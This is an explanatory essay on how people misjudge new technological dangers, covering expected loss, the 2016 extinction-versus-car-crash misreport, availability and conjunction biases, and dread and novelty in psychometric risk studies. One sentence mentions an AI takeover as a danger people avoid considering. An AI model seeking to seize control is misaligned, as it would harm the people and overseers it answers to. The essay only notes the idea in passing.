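# Why people give new technological dangers too much or too little weight: attention, novelty and the law of triviality

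## What does it mean to give a danger too much or too little weight?

The study of risk perception examines how likely people think a harm is, how much it troubles them, and what they want done about it. The subject matters largely because people's concern about a danger often doesn't match the damage it does. For example, plane crashes frighten people more than car crashes do, although driving is much deadlier than flying. Concern is harder to compare with damage when a technology is new, because its worst effects may lie in the future and nobody can count them yet.

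Critics accuse the public both of ignoring dangers and of panicking over them. The journalist Faye Flam noticed this contradiction. People often hear that they fear big, frightening events too much and everyday killers such as heart disease too little, but now a magazine was telling them that they feared human extinction too little. Peter Sandman, a consultant who advises organisations on how to talk about risk, replied in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) that both complaints are accurate. They can be, but "too much" and "too little" only have meaning relative to a standard, and people who complain about public alarm or apathy often don't state theirs.

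### Hazard, risk and expected loss

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a river in flood, a virus or a chemical plant. The risk it poses depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. People usually multiply the two to get the expected loss. For example, a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths has an expected loss of 100 deaths. This is an average over many imagined repetitions, in each of which either 1,000 people die or none do.

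Road crashes and floods are familiar hazards, and analysts can use records of past harm to count how often they happen. A far-future technological risk is a danger from a technology whose worst effects have not happened, though some people expect them in the coming years or decades. Some of these dangers are also existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The second half of that definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wanted to include outcomes that people might survive but never recover from. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses the term only for extinction, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security.

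Catastrophes short of extinction are harder to define. *Extinction of the Human Species* notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition, though one threshold in use is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. Both meet that threshold, yet hardly anyone lists them as global catastrophes, apparently because the term implies a new event with a sudden onset. Expectations about what a catastrophe looks like therefore affect which dangers count as one before anyone weighs them.

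### Four measures of concern

Perceived likelihood is how probable people say a harm is. Worry is how much it troubles them. Attention is how much they think or talk about it, and priority is where they rank it for action. The everyday word "concern" covers all four, but one can rise while another falls.

People can rate a danger as likely and still pay it little attention. Sandman recalls data (he does not cite them) in which people asked to rank the risks in their lives correctly put car crashes near the top. The same people take chances at the wheel, and he thinks they do so because the danger isn't on their minds at the time. He describes the reverse pattern in the Cold War, when many people found the prospect of a nuclear exchange so awful that their worry led them to put its likelihood low.

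Priority and action can also differ from the other measures. Willis and colleagues adapt a model from earlier research in which perceiving a risk leads to willingness to act, and then to preparation. Money, trust in the authorities and beliefs about who is responsible can affect whether one step leads to the next, so people who rate a risk as high may still do nothing about it. A poll in which few respondents name a danger as their top priority therefore doesn't show that they think it improbable or that they aren't worried about it.

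People underweight a danger when they give it less weight than it has by a stated standard, and overweight it when they give it more. Because there are four measures, one person can underweight a danger on one measure and overweight it on another.

### Road deaths against extinction

Most people first measure a danger by its expected deaths. For example, *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, puts the country's road deaths at 41,025 in 2023, 39,254 in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, or roughly 40,000 a year.

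Now suppose some event would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, and that it has a probability *p* of happening in any given year. Its expected toll is 340 million times *p*. The two dangers tie when

340,000,000 × *p* = 40,000,

which gives a *p* of about 0.00012, or 0.012% a year.

| Yearly probability of the event | Expected deaths a year | Compared with road crashes |
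|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 340,000 | 8.5 times as many |
| 0.012% (about 1 in 8,500) | about 40,000 | equal |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 3,400 | about a twelfth |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 340 | less than a hundredth |

Using the lower estimate for 2025 instead of the round 40,000 moves the tie to about 0.011%. The road figures can hardly shift the answer any further. The rest depends on *p*, which death records cannot settle. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the many days with that forecast, but extinction would happen only once and leave nobody to check the estimate. Humanity's long survival limits how likely extinction from natural causes can be, but it is much weaker evidence about technologies that have existed for a few decades or do not exist yet.

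Congress required Willis and colleagues to estimate likelihoods where they reasonably could, but they declined to build their assessment around probabilities. They would have low confidence in any figure for a very new or poorly understood risk, even one from a formal poll of experts. They cite estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to above 80%. Two people can therefore agree on every road statistic and on the multiplication, yet rank the two dangers in opposite orders without either making an arithmetic error.

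### The 2016 car-crash comparison

In 2016 newspapers reported a number for *p*. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) argued for more work on preventing worldwide disasters. A full-page pull-quote in the report attributed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction to the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. According to the quote, if that estimate was correct, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

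*Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (Meyer, 2016), in *The Atlantic*, applied the claim to the average American over a lifetime and compared it with a yearly risk of 1 in 9,395 of dying in a crash. *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die* (Geier, 2016) repeated the claim in *Fortune* a few days later. It gave a lifetime risk of 1 in 120 for car crashes (which Geier converted to 1.2% instead of 0.8%) and a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century. The 9.5% figure does follow from the premise, because a 99.9% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90.5% chance of surviving a hundred years.

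The problem lay in the premise, as a critic on Tumblr pointed out. The Stern Review had assumed the 0.1% figure in a modelling exercise about how much to count effects on future generations, and had never offered it as an empirical estimate. Sandman traces how the assumption came to be presented as a finding. The body of the 2016 report used the word "suggested", which was technically true but misleading; the pull-quote called the figure an "estimate"; and the article in *The Atlantic* dropped the "if". An erratum to the report conceded the point and linked to the critique. *The Atlantic* also corrected its story, but gave the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high.

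Such mistakes are not rare. Sandman recalls that in 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a computer model to calculate how many people an influenza pandemic would kill under a set of assumptions. The result was 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which many news reports presented as the agency's prediction.

He thought the correction did little damage to the report's main point. People take precautions against car crashes although any one driver's chance of dying is small, and the same reasoning supports precautions against extinction. That argument still holds, but the ranking of the two risks does not, because it rested only on comparing the 0.1% figure with the road statistics. A risk of 0.1% a year puts extinction in the top row of the table above, but no evidence supports that placement.

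### Sandman on overreaction and neglect

The more lasting part of Sandman's reply explains why people err in both directions. When a danger is terrible but unlikely, people have reason both to take precautions and to get on with life. Few can keep both the severity and the low probability in mind, so they focus on one and play down the other. Which one they focus on depends on what he calls outrage, meaning how upsetting a risk is, regardless of how much harm it is likely to do. He compares two hazards. One kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country. The other has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Each has an expected toll of 50 deaths a year, but he thinks people will tolerate the first and refuse the second.

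Sandman gives five reasons why extinction doesn't terrify everyone, though by that logic it should. Fear can become unbearable and turn into denial. People may see nothing useful to do, or feel that the job belongs to somebody else. A catastrophe larger than any on record may sound so improbable that they treat it as impossible. And they may dislike the remedy more than the danger. Some Americans in the 1980s feared Soviet domination more than the arms race, and the promised benefits of artificial intelligence make people reluctant to consider an AI takeover.

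These reasons are plausible and come from four decades of practice. But if too little outrage leads to neglect, and too much leads to denial and so also to neglect, the theory can fit almost any reaction after the event and gives little help in predicting one. His judgement that, other things equal, people are likelier to overreact to rare disasters also deserves some caution, since most of the clients who hired him over such risks wanted the public calmer. And when he agrees that people pay too little attention to extinction, he cannot be using expected deaths, because he accepts that nobody can reliably estimate the probability. He relies instead on a common intuition that the chance is "not trivial", which may be a fair reason for some precaution but doesn't establish how much.

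### Yardsticks other than expected deaths

Even with a reliable *p*, a reasonable person could decline to rank dangers by expected deaths alone, partly because dangers can do other kinds of harm. Willis and colleagues also consider damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings. On their view, an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it stopped civil society from functioning.

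Many people also care about fairness and consent. A driver chooses to drive and benefits from it, while the neighbours of a chemical plant may have had no say and may see none of the profit. Sandman counts unfairness and coercion among the things that raise outrage independently of the harm. A strong reaction to them is a mistake if danger is measured in expected deaths. But someone who objects more to an imposed risk than to a chosen one of the same size may have counted the deaths correctly and be objecting to the unfairness or coercion itself.

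Whether a society can recover from a harm can greatly change the comparison. It can recover from a bad year on the roads, but extinction also removes everyone who would have lived later. Willis and colleagues cite a figure of perhaps 80 trillion future people, under certain assumptions. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, an extinction risk of one in two billion a year has the same expected toll as American roads, compared with one in 8,500 if only present Americans count. Bostrom accepts this kind of reasoning and concludes that reducing existential risk should dominate any impersonal concern for humankind. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that it sets up a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Other critics hold that people owe more to those who are suffering now, especially the most vulnerable, and defenders of the long view reply that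 such loyalties are too parochial. More data on hazards would not settle this disagreement, which changes the risk needed to match the toll of the roads by a factor of more than 200,000.

How much weight a danger deserves also depends on what extra effort would achieve. Willis and colleagues estimate that the largest volcanic eruptions happen roughly once every 15,000 years, and that asteroids about three kilometres across strike once every 10 million years. They find no credible way to prevent an eruption, but astronomers can look for asteroids and engineers can try to deflect them. Someone deciding where the next dollar for prevention would do most good might therefore rank asteroids first, even though they strike far less often. For technologies, the calculation has to include benefits too, since a precaution that stops a harmful use may also stop a valuable one.

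### Is the danger from AI far off?

People disagree about whether artificial intelligence is a far-future risk. Forecasts current in 2026 place the arrival of advanced AI anywhere from the late 2020s to about 2050, partly because forecasters mean different things by the term, and a disaster need not come when the technology does. Willis and colleagues included AI in an assessment with a 30-year horizon. They allow for a slow route to catastrophe, in which harms build up as institutions hand more critical systems to AI, and they also describe critics who point to harms already under way, such as invasions of privacy. Only the worst effects are still in the future, and people who expect them in three years may think the public worries too little, while people who expect them in thirty may think the same level of worry is too much.

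## Why do people misjudge how likely rare and unprecedented events are?

Most people decide whether to worry about a danger by quickly estimating its probability from what they can remember or imagine, rather than looking it up. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied the mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that people use to make such estimates. One of these, the availability heuristic, became a standard explanation for why people misjudge uncommon dangers, although some of the best-known evidence for it has held up poorly.

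### Judging by what comes to mind

Common things are usually easier to remember than rare ones. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argue in *Availability* that people can therefore judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They don't need to count the examples, or even finish recalling them. In one study, students had seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the numbers that students then produced.

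Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind fails when the examples are easy to recall for some other reason. Tversky and Kahneman played students recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. Students asked to write down the names they remembered listed more of the very famous ones. Other students were asked whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

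Their best-known example asks whether the letter K is more often the first or the third letter of an English word. Words that begin with K come to mind more easily, but K is about twice as common in third place. Out of 152 people who judged K and four other consonants, 105 thought that most of the five were more common in first place, although all five are more common in third. However, the researchers had picked these letters from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place, so judging by how easily words come to mind would have given the right answer for most consonants.

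### Judged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) tested how well people judge the frequency of real dangers. They arranged 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox (no deaths) to heart disease, in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, said which cause killed more people and how many times more.

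People could usually pick the deadlier of two causes of death when it killed at least twice as many people as the other, but they made some very large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose strokes, and on average the students thought accidents were about 25 times deadlier. Most of the students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed 20 times as many.

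In another experiment, students estimated how many people each cause kills per year. One group received the number of deaths from car crashes, 50,000, as a starting point. The table shows some of that group's average estimates.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate | Estimate against actual deaths | Estimate against the trend for causes equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 times too high | 2.0 times as high |
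| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 8 times too high | 1.8 times as high |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 4 times too high | 1.8 times as high |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 2.5 times too low | 0.65 times as high |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2 times too low | 2.1 times as high |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 18 times too low | 0.34 times as high |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 20 times too low | 0.54 times as high |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 7 times too low | 1.7 times as high |
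| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 28 times too low | 0.49 times as high |

The students made two kinds of error. They overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, and in this group the switch came at about 800 deaths a year. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that were equally common. The last column measures this second error.

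Popular accounts often treat these errors as one. These students put homicide deaths at less than half the actual number, for example, although people supposedly overestimate them. They overestimated homicide only relative to their estimates for other causes with similar death tolls. The narrow range of their estimates may also have little to do with vivid memories. Lichtenstein and colleagues gave a second group a much lower starting point, 1,000 deaths from electrocution, and its estimates were lower for 34 of the 41 causes. Apparently people start from the number they are given and adjust it too little.

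Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 new students that publicity and how easy an event is to imagine can distort such judgements, and asked them to guard against this bias. They did no better than students who had received no warning. In a further test, the researchers showed students the earlier wrong answers and asked for better ones. Those who also received an explanation of the bias improved on the old answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not.

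### Do people really overestimate dramatic deaths?

The 1978 results became a textbook illustration of availability, but the evidence for an effect of drama came from looking at which causes of death lay above or below a fitted curve, without a statistical test. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran that test on the 1978 data and on two later studies, one German and one Swiss, that used nearly the same causes of death. In all three, the media overrepresented dramatic deaths. There was moderate evidence that people's estimates leaned the same way in the 1978 data, but they did not in the German and Swiss data. Taken together, the three studies gave moderate evidence that drama makes no difference to how people rank causes of death by frequency. Most of the other studies that had collected only people's estimates also showed no effect.

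Pachur found that the number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor in all three datasets. So people may still judge by the examples they remember while discounting those they know only from the news. His analysis used rankings, which can hide differences in size, and averages across participants. It also covered only perceived likelihood, so frequent news coverage could still make people worry more about a danger without changing how common they think it is.

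This is reassuring about familiar hazards, but it doesn't settle how people judge new ones. If people base their estimates on what has happened to those they know, a catastrophe that has never happened should seem very unlikely to them. But without personal examples, they may instead rely on films and news reports that they would otherwise discount. None of these studies can show which happens, because every cause of death in them had killed people before.

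### Events that have never happened

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems too unusual for the past to be any guide, people judge its likelihood by trying to imagine a story that leads from the present to the event. If no reasonable story comes to mind, the event seems impossible or nearly so. If many do, or one is especially compelling, it seems likely. Someone who cannot picture how an engineered virus would escape from a laboratory may dismiss the danger, while someone who has just watched a film about such an escape may expect one soon.

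Tversky and Kahneman similarly suggested that many people must have found an accidental nuclear war more probable after seeing a vivid film about one, though they were appealing to readers' own experience and did not report an experiment. They also expected people to imagine only simple stories, in which one or two things change and everything else stays the same. If so, disasters with several interacting causes would be especially hard to foresee.

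Their best evidence for neglect came from the geographer Robert Kates, who studied how people on flood plains dealt with the risk. He wrote that they seemed to be "very much prisoners of their experience". The largest flood they remembered set a limit on the losses they thought worth planning for. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then worked at an institute concerned with artificial intelligence, applied the point to human extinction. He noted that people often refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy makes it cheap. Dams stop small floods, so people feel safe and build on the plain, and the rare flood that overtops the dam can do so much damage that average yearly losses rise.

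Yudkowsky concluded that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that psychologists have made similar arguments about new kinds of risk and major catastrophes in general. It also cites two surveys in which a slight majority thought that humanity would not go extinct, and most of the rest put extinction at least 500 years away. Those answers are consistent with Yudkowsky's explanation, but the respondents may also have judged the risk correctly. As with the road-death comparison, there is no agreed probability to check their answers against.

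When people have no memory of a kind of disaster, fiction can shape their judgment instead, but it covers some disasters more than others. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called the result good-story bias. People who get their sense of what is realistic from films and novels will tend to overestimate how likely disasters are if they make good stories. Heroes fighting off an army of robots gives a film a plot, but few people have seen a film in which everybody dies suddenly and without warning, because it would have almost no plot. That outcome may therefore strike them as far-fetched. Bostrom offered this as a reason to distrust one's intuitions and did not test it. If he is right, people could give too much weight to a robot uprising and too little to other ways technology might end human life, and a survey question about "the danger from technology" would mix the two errors.

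### Why detailed stories seem more likely

Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true, but people easily miss this. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with a description of an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. Students had to rank several statements about her by probability, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Yudkowsky reports that 89% of 88 students ranked the second statement above the first. But every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Linda's description sounds like a feminist and not at all like a bank teller, and people judged how well each statement fitted the description instead of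 how likely it was.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its scenario was only one of many ways relations could have broken down. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the sequence easier to believe.

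People made the error even when money was at stake. In one experiment, students could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 students, 65% chose a longer sequence over a shorter one that it contained. Yudkowsky considers the fallacy robust because many attempts to explain it away as a misunderstanding of the question have failed. However, how often people commit it depends on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that far fewer people did so when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description.

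People also tend to make the opposite error with outcomes that can come about in many ways. Suppose a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48,

which is lower than most people guess. Now suppose there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of striking. The chance of escaping them all is again 0.48, so the chance that at least one strikes is 0.52, which is higher than most people guess. Yudkowsky points out that extinction is an outcome of the second kind, since any of several causes would be enough, including some that nobody has thought of. People may therefore overestimate each detailed account of how the world could end and still underestimate the total. The same applies to reassurance. An account of how a treaty, an inspection agency and a technical fix will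 together keep a weapon under control may sound convincing because it is detailed, yet all three parts have to work.

### Described and experienced risks

So far people have had to work out a probability for themselves. Other experiments tell them the probability and look at how much it influences their choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a curve to people's choices between gambles with stated odds. If *p* is the stated probability, its weight in the decision is

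*w*(*p*) = *p*^*g* / (*p*^*g* + (1 − *p*)^*g*)^(1/*g*).

The number *g* measures how far the weights depart from the stated probabilities. If *g* were 1, the two would be equal. For losses, the researchers estimated *g* at 0.69. This gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69), or about 0.04, so people treat a stated 1% roughly as if it were 4%. By the same formula, 10% counts as about 17%, but 90% counts as only about 77%.

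Giving a risk too much weight in a decision does not show that someone misjudges how likely it is. A person can accept that a loss has a 1% chance and still pay four times its expected cost to avoid it. The weighting formula is also least reliable for the smallest risks. It turns one in a million into about 72 in a million, but Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them altogether.

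When people learn the odds from experience rather than from a description, they tend to give rare events too little weight instead of too much. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, told one group of students the probabilities in each gamble. A second group saw only two buttons, which they could press as often as they liked to see the outcomes before making a single choice that counted. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had tried the buttons.

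Much of the difference comes from small samples. Somebody who presses the second button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Real hazards can go unseen for much longer. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of not happening in 50 years. Most people who live with that risk for 50 years will therefore never see the disaster, and if they judge by experience, they will put the risk near zero. About 31% will see it once and likewise put the risk at 2% a year, double the true figure. The rest will see it more than once. The average of all these estimates is correct, but most people underestimate the risk and a minority overestimate it. Nobody can overestimate the risk of extinction in this way, because no one survives the event to learn from it.

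The gap between choices based on described risks and choices based on experienced ones has replicated well. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples explained more of the gap than any other factor. Some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its probability predicts, and researchers still disagree about why. The size of the gap also varied with the kind of gamble.

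Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, used the distinction to explain why climate change alarmed so few people. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that most people learn about the climate from the weather they live through. Few of them had suffered serious harm that they could recognise as an effect of climate change. Climate scientists rely on statistics and models, and were more worried. If she was right, public alarm would grow as people experienced the damage, possibly too late to prevent much of it. The distinction fits climate change less well than floods, however, because gradual warming is not a rare event that people either see or miss. The public had also heard the scientists' descriptions, so the distinction explains weak alarm only if experience counts for more than description when people have both.

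When a technology's worst effects lie in the future, people can judge the danger from forecasts and films or from the years that have passed without a catastrophe. The gambling experiments predict that they will give it too much weight if they rely on the forecasts and films, and too little if they rely on the uneventful years.

### One year or thirty

The same risk can also look large or small depending on how it is described. A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage, a common length in the United States. The 1% figure is easy to dismiss, even though both figures describe the same risk.

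In 1978, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested whether people would be more willing to wear seat belts if they heard the risk of driving over a lifetime instead of a single trip. They told some people that a single car trip had about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of ending in a fatal accident, and others that the chance over a lifetime of driving was about 1 in 100. Of those who heard the lifetime figures, 39% said they would wear seat belts more, against 10% of those who heard the single-trip figures, though they may not have acted on these intentions. Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, found that people also saw more danger in a flood risk when they read its probability over a longer period, such as 30 years, instead of one year.

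*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with money at stake, in which people were more willing to protect themselves when the probability was stated for a longer period. The difference did not shrink when they decided repeatedly and learned the outcome each time, although experience often outweighs description and several quiet years could have weakened the effect.

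Calculations like these, including the one behind *Fortune*'s 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, treat the chance as constant from year to year. Engineers can often defend that assumption for a river whose floods they have measured for decades, but the yearly danger from a new technology may rise as more people use it or fall as people learn to control it.

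## Why do new and dreaded hazards alarm people more than familiar ones?

People can think that a hazard kills very few people and still call it the riskiest on a list. In surveys in the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and a group of students estimated that nuclear power caused fewer American deaths in an average year than any of 29 other activities and technologies, yet both groups ranked it as the riskiest of the 30. Misjudged yearly death tolls can't explain that ranking, so psychologists examined other qualities of a hazard, such as whether it is new, whether people can control it and whether it could kill many people at once.

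### From accident records to ratings

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer which risks society accepts from the risks it already tolerated. He compared the deaths from various activities with their economic benefits, and concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from equally beneficial ones imposed on them. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, gives sailing one's own boat as an example of a voluntary risk and taking a car ferry as an involuntary one, but objects that nobody forces passengers onto a ferry. The sailor also steers the boat, so the difference might come from control instead of choice. People may also tolerate a risk only because they don't know about it.

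In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Some participants judged the risk of dying from each activity or technology. They gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so that something twice as risky got 20. Other participants judged benefits in the same way. Everyone then rated all 30 hazards from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. Research that has people rate many hazards on the same scales, to find out which qualities predict perceived risk, is called the psychometric paradigm.

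### How nine ratings become two dimensions

Averaging the answers gives a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns. Many of the columns are correlated. In 2013, for example, hazards that seemed poorly known to science also seemed poorly known to the people exposed to them (a correlation of 0.85), and dreaded hazards also seemed more likely to be fatal (0.75). Factor analysis is used to find a few underlying dimensions that could account for these correlations.

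The method in both studies finds the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the variation between hazards. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. If *R* is the nine-by-nine table of correlations, each set of weights *v* satisfies

*Rv* = λ*v*,

and λ/9 is the share of the variation that it captures. Fox-Glassman and Weber found values of 4.23 and 3.31 for λ, so two dimensions captured 47% and 37% of the variation. The next table shows how strongly each quality correlated with each dimension.

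| Quality | Unknown risk | Dread risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly known to those exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| New | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Poorly known to science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Kills many people at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Likely to be fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Researchers name the dimensions themselves, based on which qualities go together, and the grouping varies between studies. In the 1978 results, dread and the potential to kill many people at once belonged about equally to both dimensions. Later studies used more hazards and more scales, including one for whether people can observe the harm. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) summarised these studies and made "dread risk" and "unknown risk" the standard pair. *Public health crisis as a stress test* examined American views of COVID-19,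 mpox and the vaccines against them. For half of these, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third dimension.

Even so, the two dimensions are a convenient way to map hazards. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article, describes ratings of about 90 activities and technologies. People considered dynamite deadly but fairly controllable. They thought microwave ovens had delayed and poorly understood effects, but were voluntary to use and unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

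### Why experts ranked nuclear power twentieth

*Perception of risk* compares how four American groups ranked 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest. One of the groups was drawn from the Active Club, an association of business and professional people.

| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
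| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with yearly deaths, compared with between 0.5 and 0.6 for the lay groups. Lay people rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of almost every scale. Many thought it caused very few deaths in an ordinary year but would cause thousands in an exceptionally bad one. They apparently meant something different by "risk" than the experts, who used it to mean expected deaths.

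However, there were only 15 experts, all risk assessors, and they rated everything from skiing to surgery. Sjöberg doubts that anyone could be an expert on so many different hazards. He and his colleagues surveyed specialists instead, and found that nuclear engineers and scientists judged the risks of nuclear power to be much lower than the public did, but agreed with the public about radon, a natural radioactive gas. Food experts likewise gave lower ratings than the public mainly to the risks they were responsible for. The ratings don't show whether specialists judge these risks to be lower because they know more about them or because they have an interest in thinking them small.

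### What does novelty add to dread?

The evidence for dread is much stronger than the evidence for novelty, though writers on risk often mention the two together. In the 1978 data, how risky people thought a hazard was had a correlation of 0.64 with dread but only 0.05 with how new the hazard seemed. Nuclear power was extreme on both, which may have made novelty seem more important than it is. In 2013, people rated vaccinations and food colouring as newer than most hazards on the list but put both near the bottom for risk.

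A correlation near zero can hide a real effect if new hazards also differ from old ones in other ways. Fox-Glassman and Weber therefore estimated the effect of each quality with the other eight held constant. Average scores for perceived risk ranged from 17 to 77. Each one-point step towards "new" added 14.4 points, while a step towards "delayed" added 1.4, too little to distinguish from no effect. Each step towards the people exposed knowing less about a risk went with a score 17.3 points lower. The qualities that make up unknown risk therefore do not all affect perceived risk in the same way. When the two dimensions were the only predictors, perceived risk was higher for more dreaded hazards and lower for more "unknown" ones. Handguns, which people dread and understand well, had the highest perceived risk. Neither study included a question about whether the harm was observable, so they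 cannot show what that quality adds.

These estimates are fragile because they rest on 30 hazards and nine overlapping qualities. The same calculation implies that people see more risk in hazards they can control, which is hard to believe. The list also contains almost nothing new. In 2013, people placed only nuclear power on the "new" side of the scale's midpoint, and just barely.

A larger survey found little effect of novelty. In *Explaining Individual Risk Perception* (2004), Sjöberg analysed answers from 2,523 people in municipalities that were debating whether to host nuclear waste. How new they thought the risk was barely predicted how large they thought it was. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he concluded from several decades of research that novelty matters little in general. However, his nuclear waste data compare people's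 views of a single hazard, and the difference in novelty between an old technology and a new one might matter more.

New technologies may also alarm people for reasons that often accompany newness but are separate from it. *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (Sjöberg, 2000) reports two studies, one on nuclear waste and one on a possible disaster like the one at Chernobyl. The belief that a technology interferes with nature predicted perceived risk much better than the standard dimensions did, and those dimensions added little or nothing once that belief was taken into account. People could raise this objection to a genetically modified crop that had been sold for decades, but not to a new kind of bicycle.

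### Does alarm fade with use?

If newness alarms people, alarm should fade as they get used to a technology. In 1978 people rated nuclear power as an extremely unknown risk, and by 2013 it ranked tenth out of 30 on that measure. It still ranked second for perceived risk, after handguns. People dreaded commercial aviation less in 2013, but flying had also become much safer. Pesticides and spray cans seemed less unknown, but governments had tightened the rules on both. People dreaded vaccinations more than in 1978 and rated them as more unknown, despite 35 more years of use and a better safety record.

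Overall, participants said that a hazard "should be safer" in 26% of their judgements, down from 50% in 1978. Familiarity could explain the drop, but many of the hazards had also become less deadly. The 1978 group also differed from the later one, as it consisted mostly of environmentally minded League members and their husbands. Both samples were too small for a statistical comparison of how judgements of individual hazards had changed.

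People can also come to dread a hazard more as they learn more about it. McDaniels (1988), in *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power*, surveyed a small sample just before and just after the 1986 disaster. Afterwards people felt the risks of nuclear power were better known, and they dreaded them more.

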